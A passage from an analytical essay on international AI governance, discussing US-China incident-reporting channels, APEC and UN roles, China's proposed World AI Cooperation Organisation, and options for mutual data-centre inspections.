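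Another problem is that a channel may go unanswered in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. That call was political, and ministers had reasons to avoid it. Engineers with a narrow job might answer when ministers would not, especially if they had already exchanged a few dozen minor notices. Regular tests would show whether the engineers respond, as Australia and Malaysia found with the ASEAN Regional Forum's cyber contacts.

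### Who should make the rules

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the bilateral relationship allows, but he still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. This is a fairly typical argument for starting with a bilateral channel. The two countries have most of the leading developers, and they can share sensitive information without showing it to 19 other governments. Bessent presented the dialogue as a chance to show how "two nations can reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

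If Washington and Beijing write an incident procedure first, APEC could later offer it to Malaysia, Singapore and others that host data centres. Those governments would have had no part in drafting it, but both powers would already have accepted it. This would reverse the order followed for encounters at sea, where a regional symposium wrote the rules first and the two defence ministries copied them. However, the bilateral talks may lapse, as they did after Geneva, leaving APEC with no procedure to offer.

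China says it has always wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and is also willing to talk to the United States. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said this on 28 September when a foreign reporter asked whether the new channel with Washington was closer to American thinking than to China's own broader approach, according to the Hong Kong agency China Review News. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it in August 2025, but neither can carry out inspections. In a UN-centred system, regional bodies would mostly prepare common positions and help members build expertise. Many states at the UNIDIR consultations saw the role of regional bodies in roughly this way.

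China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Chinese officials have said it could be based in Shanghai. In his speech to APEC's leaders at Gyeongju, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, Xi (2025) said it should help countries cooperate on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards". The AI Initiative adopted at the same summit does not mention the organisation. The reporter who questioned Guo in September 2026 said China had recently founded such an organisation, and the published answer neither confirms nor disputes this.

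The proposed organisation would overlap with regional bodies more than the UN does. Its offer of training, standards and shared technology resembles what APEC and the ASEAN AI Safety Network already promise, and China can fund it much more heavily. Xi's description includes governance rules but no inspections. The organisation would be based in Shanghai and the United States is unlikely to join, so, like the SCO, it probably could not host commitments between the two largest AI powers.

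The American government objects to global authority over AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the United States has been willing to work with smaller groups, and by 16 November 2026 it had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. China News Service (2026) reports that when asked about the agreement that day, Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles. A group of suppliers could keep good records of where chips go, but would have to do so without China's help.

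The United States objects to giving control to international officials, and a regional inspectorate would have such officials too, so calling it Asian or Pacific would do little to make it acceptable. National teams could instead visit each other's sites, as Soviet and American officers did under the Stockholm Document. This would avoid the objection, although both governments would still have to open their data centres to a rival.

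China's idea of regional cooperation is another difficulty. In *Building an Asia-Pacific Community*, his speech at the Shenzhen summit, Xi (2026) called for "open regionalism" and cooperation that accommodates "the comfort level of all parties". The ASEAN Regional Forum has worked at its members' comfort level since 1995, and it still has no risk reduction centre. Vietnam hosts APEC in 2027, followed by Mexico and Singapore. Any of them could put incident reporting on the agenda, but would need American and Chinese consent to include it in a leaders' text.
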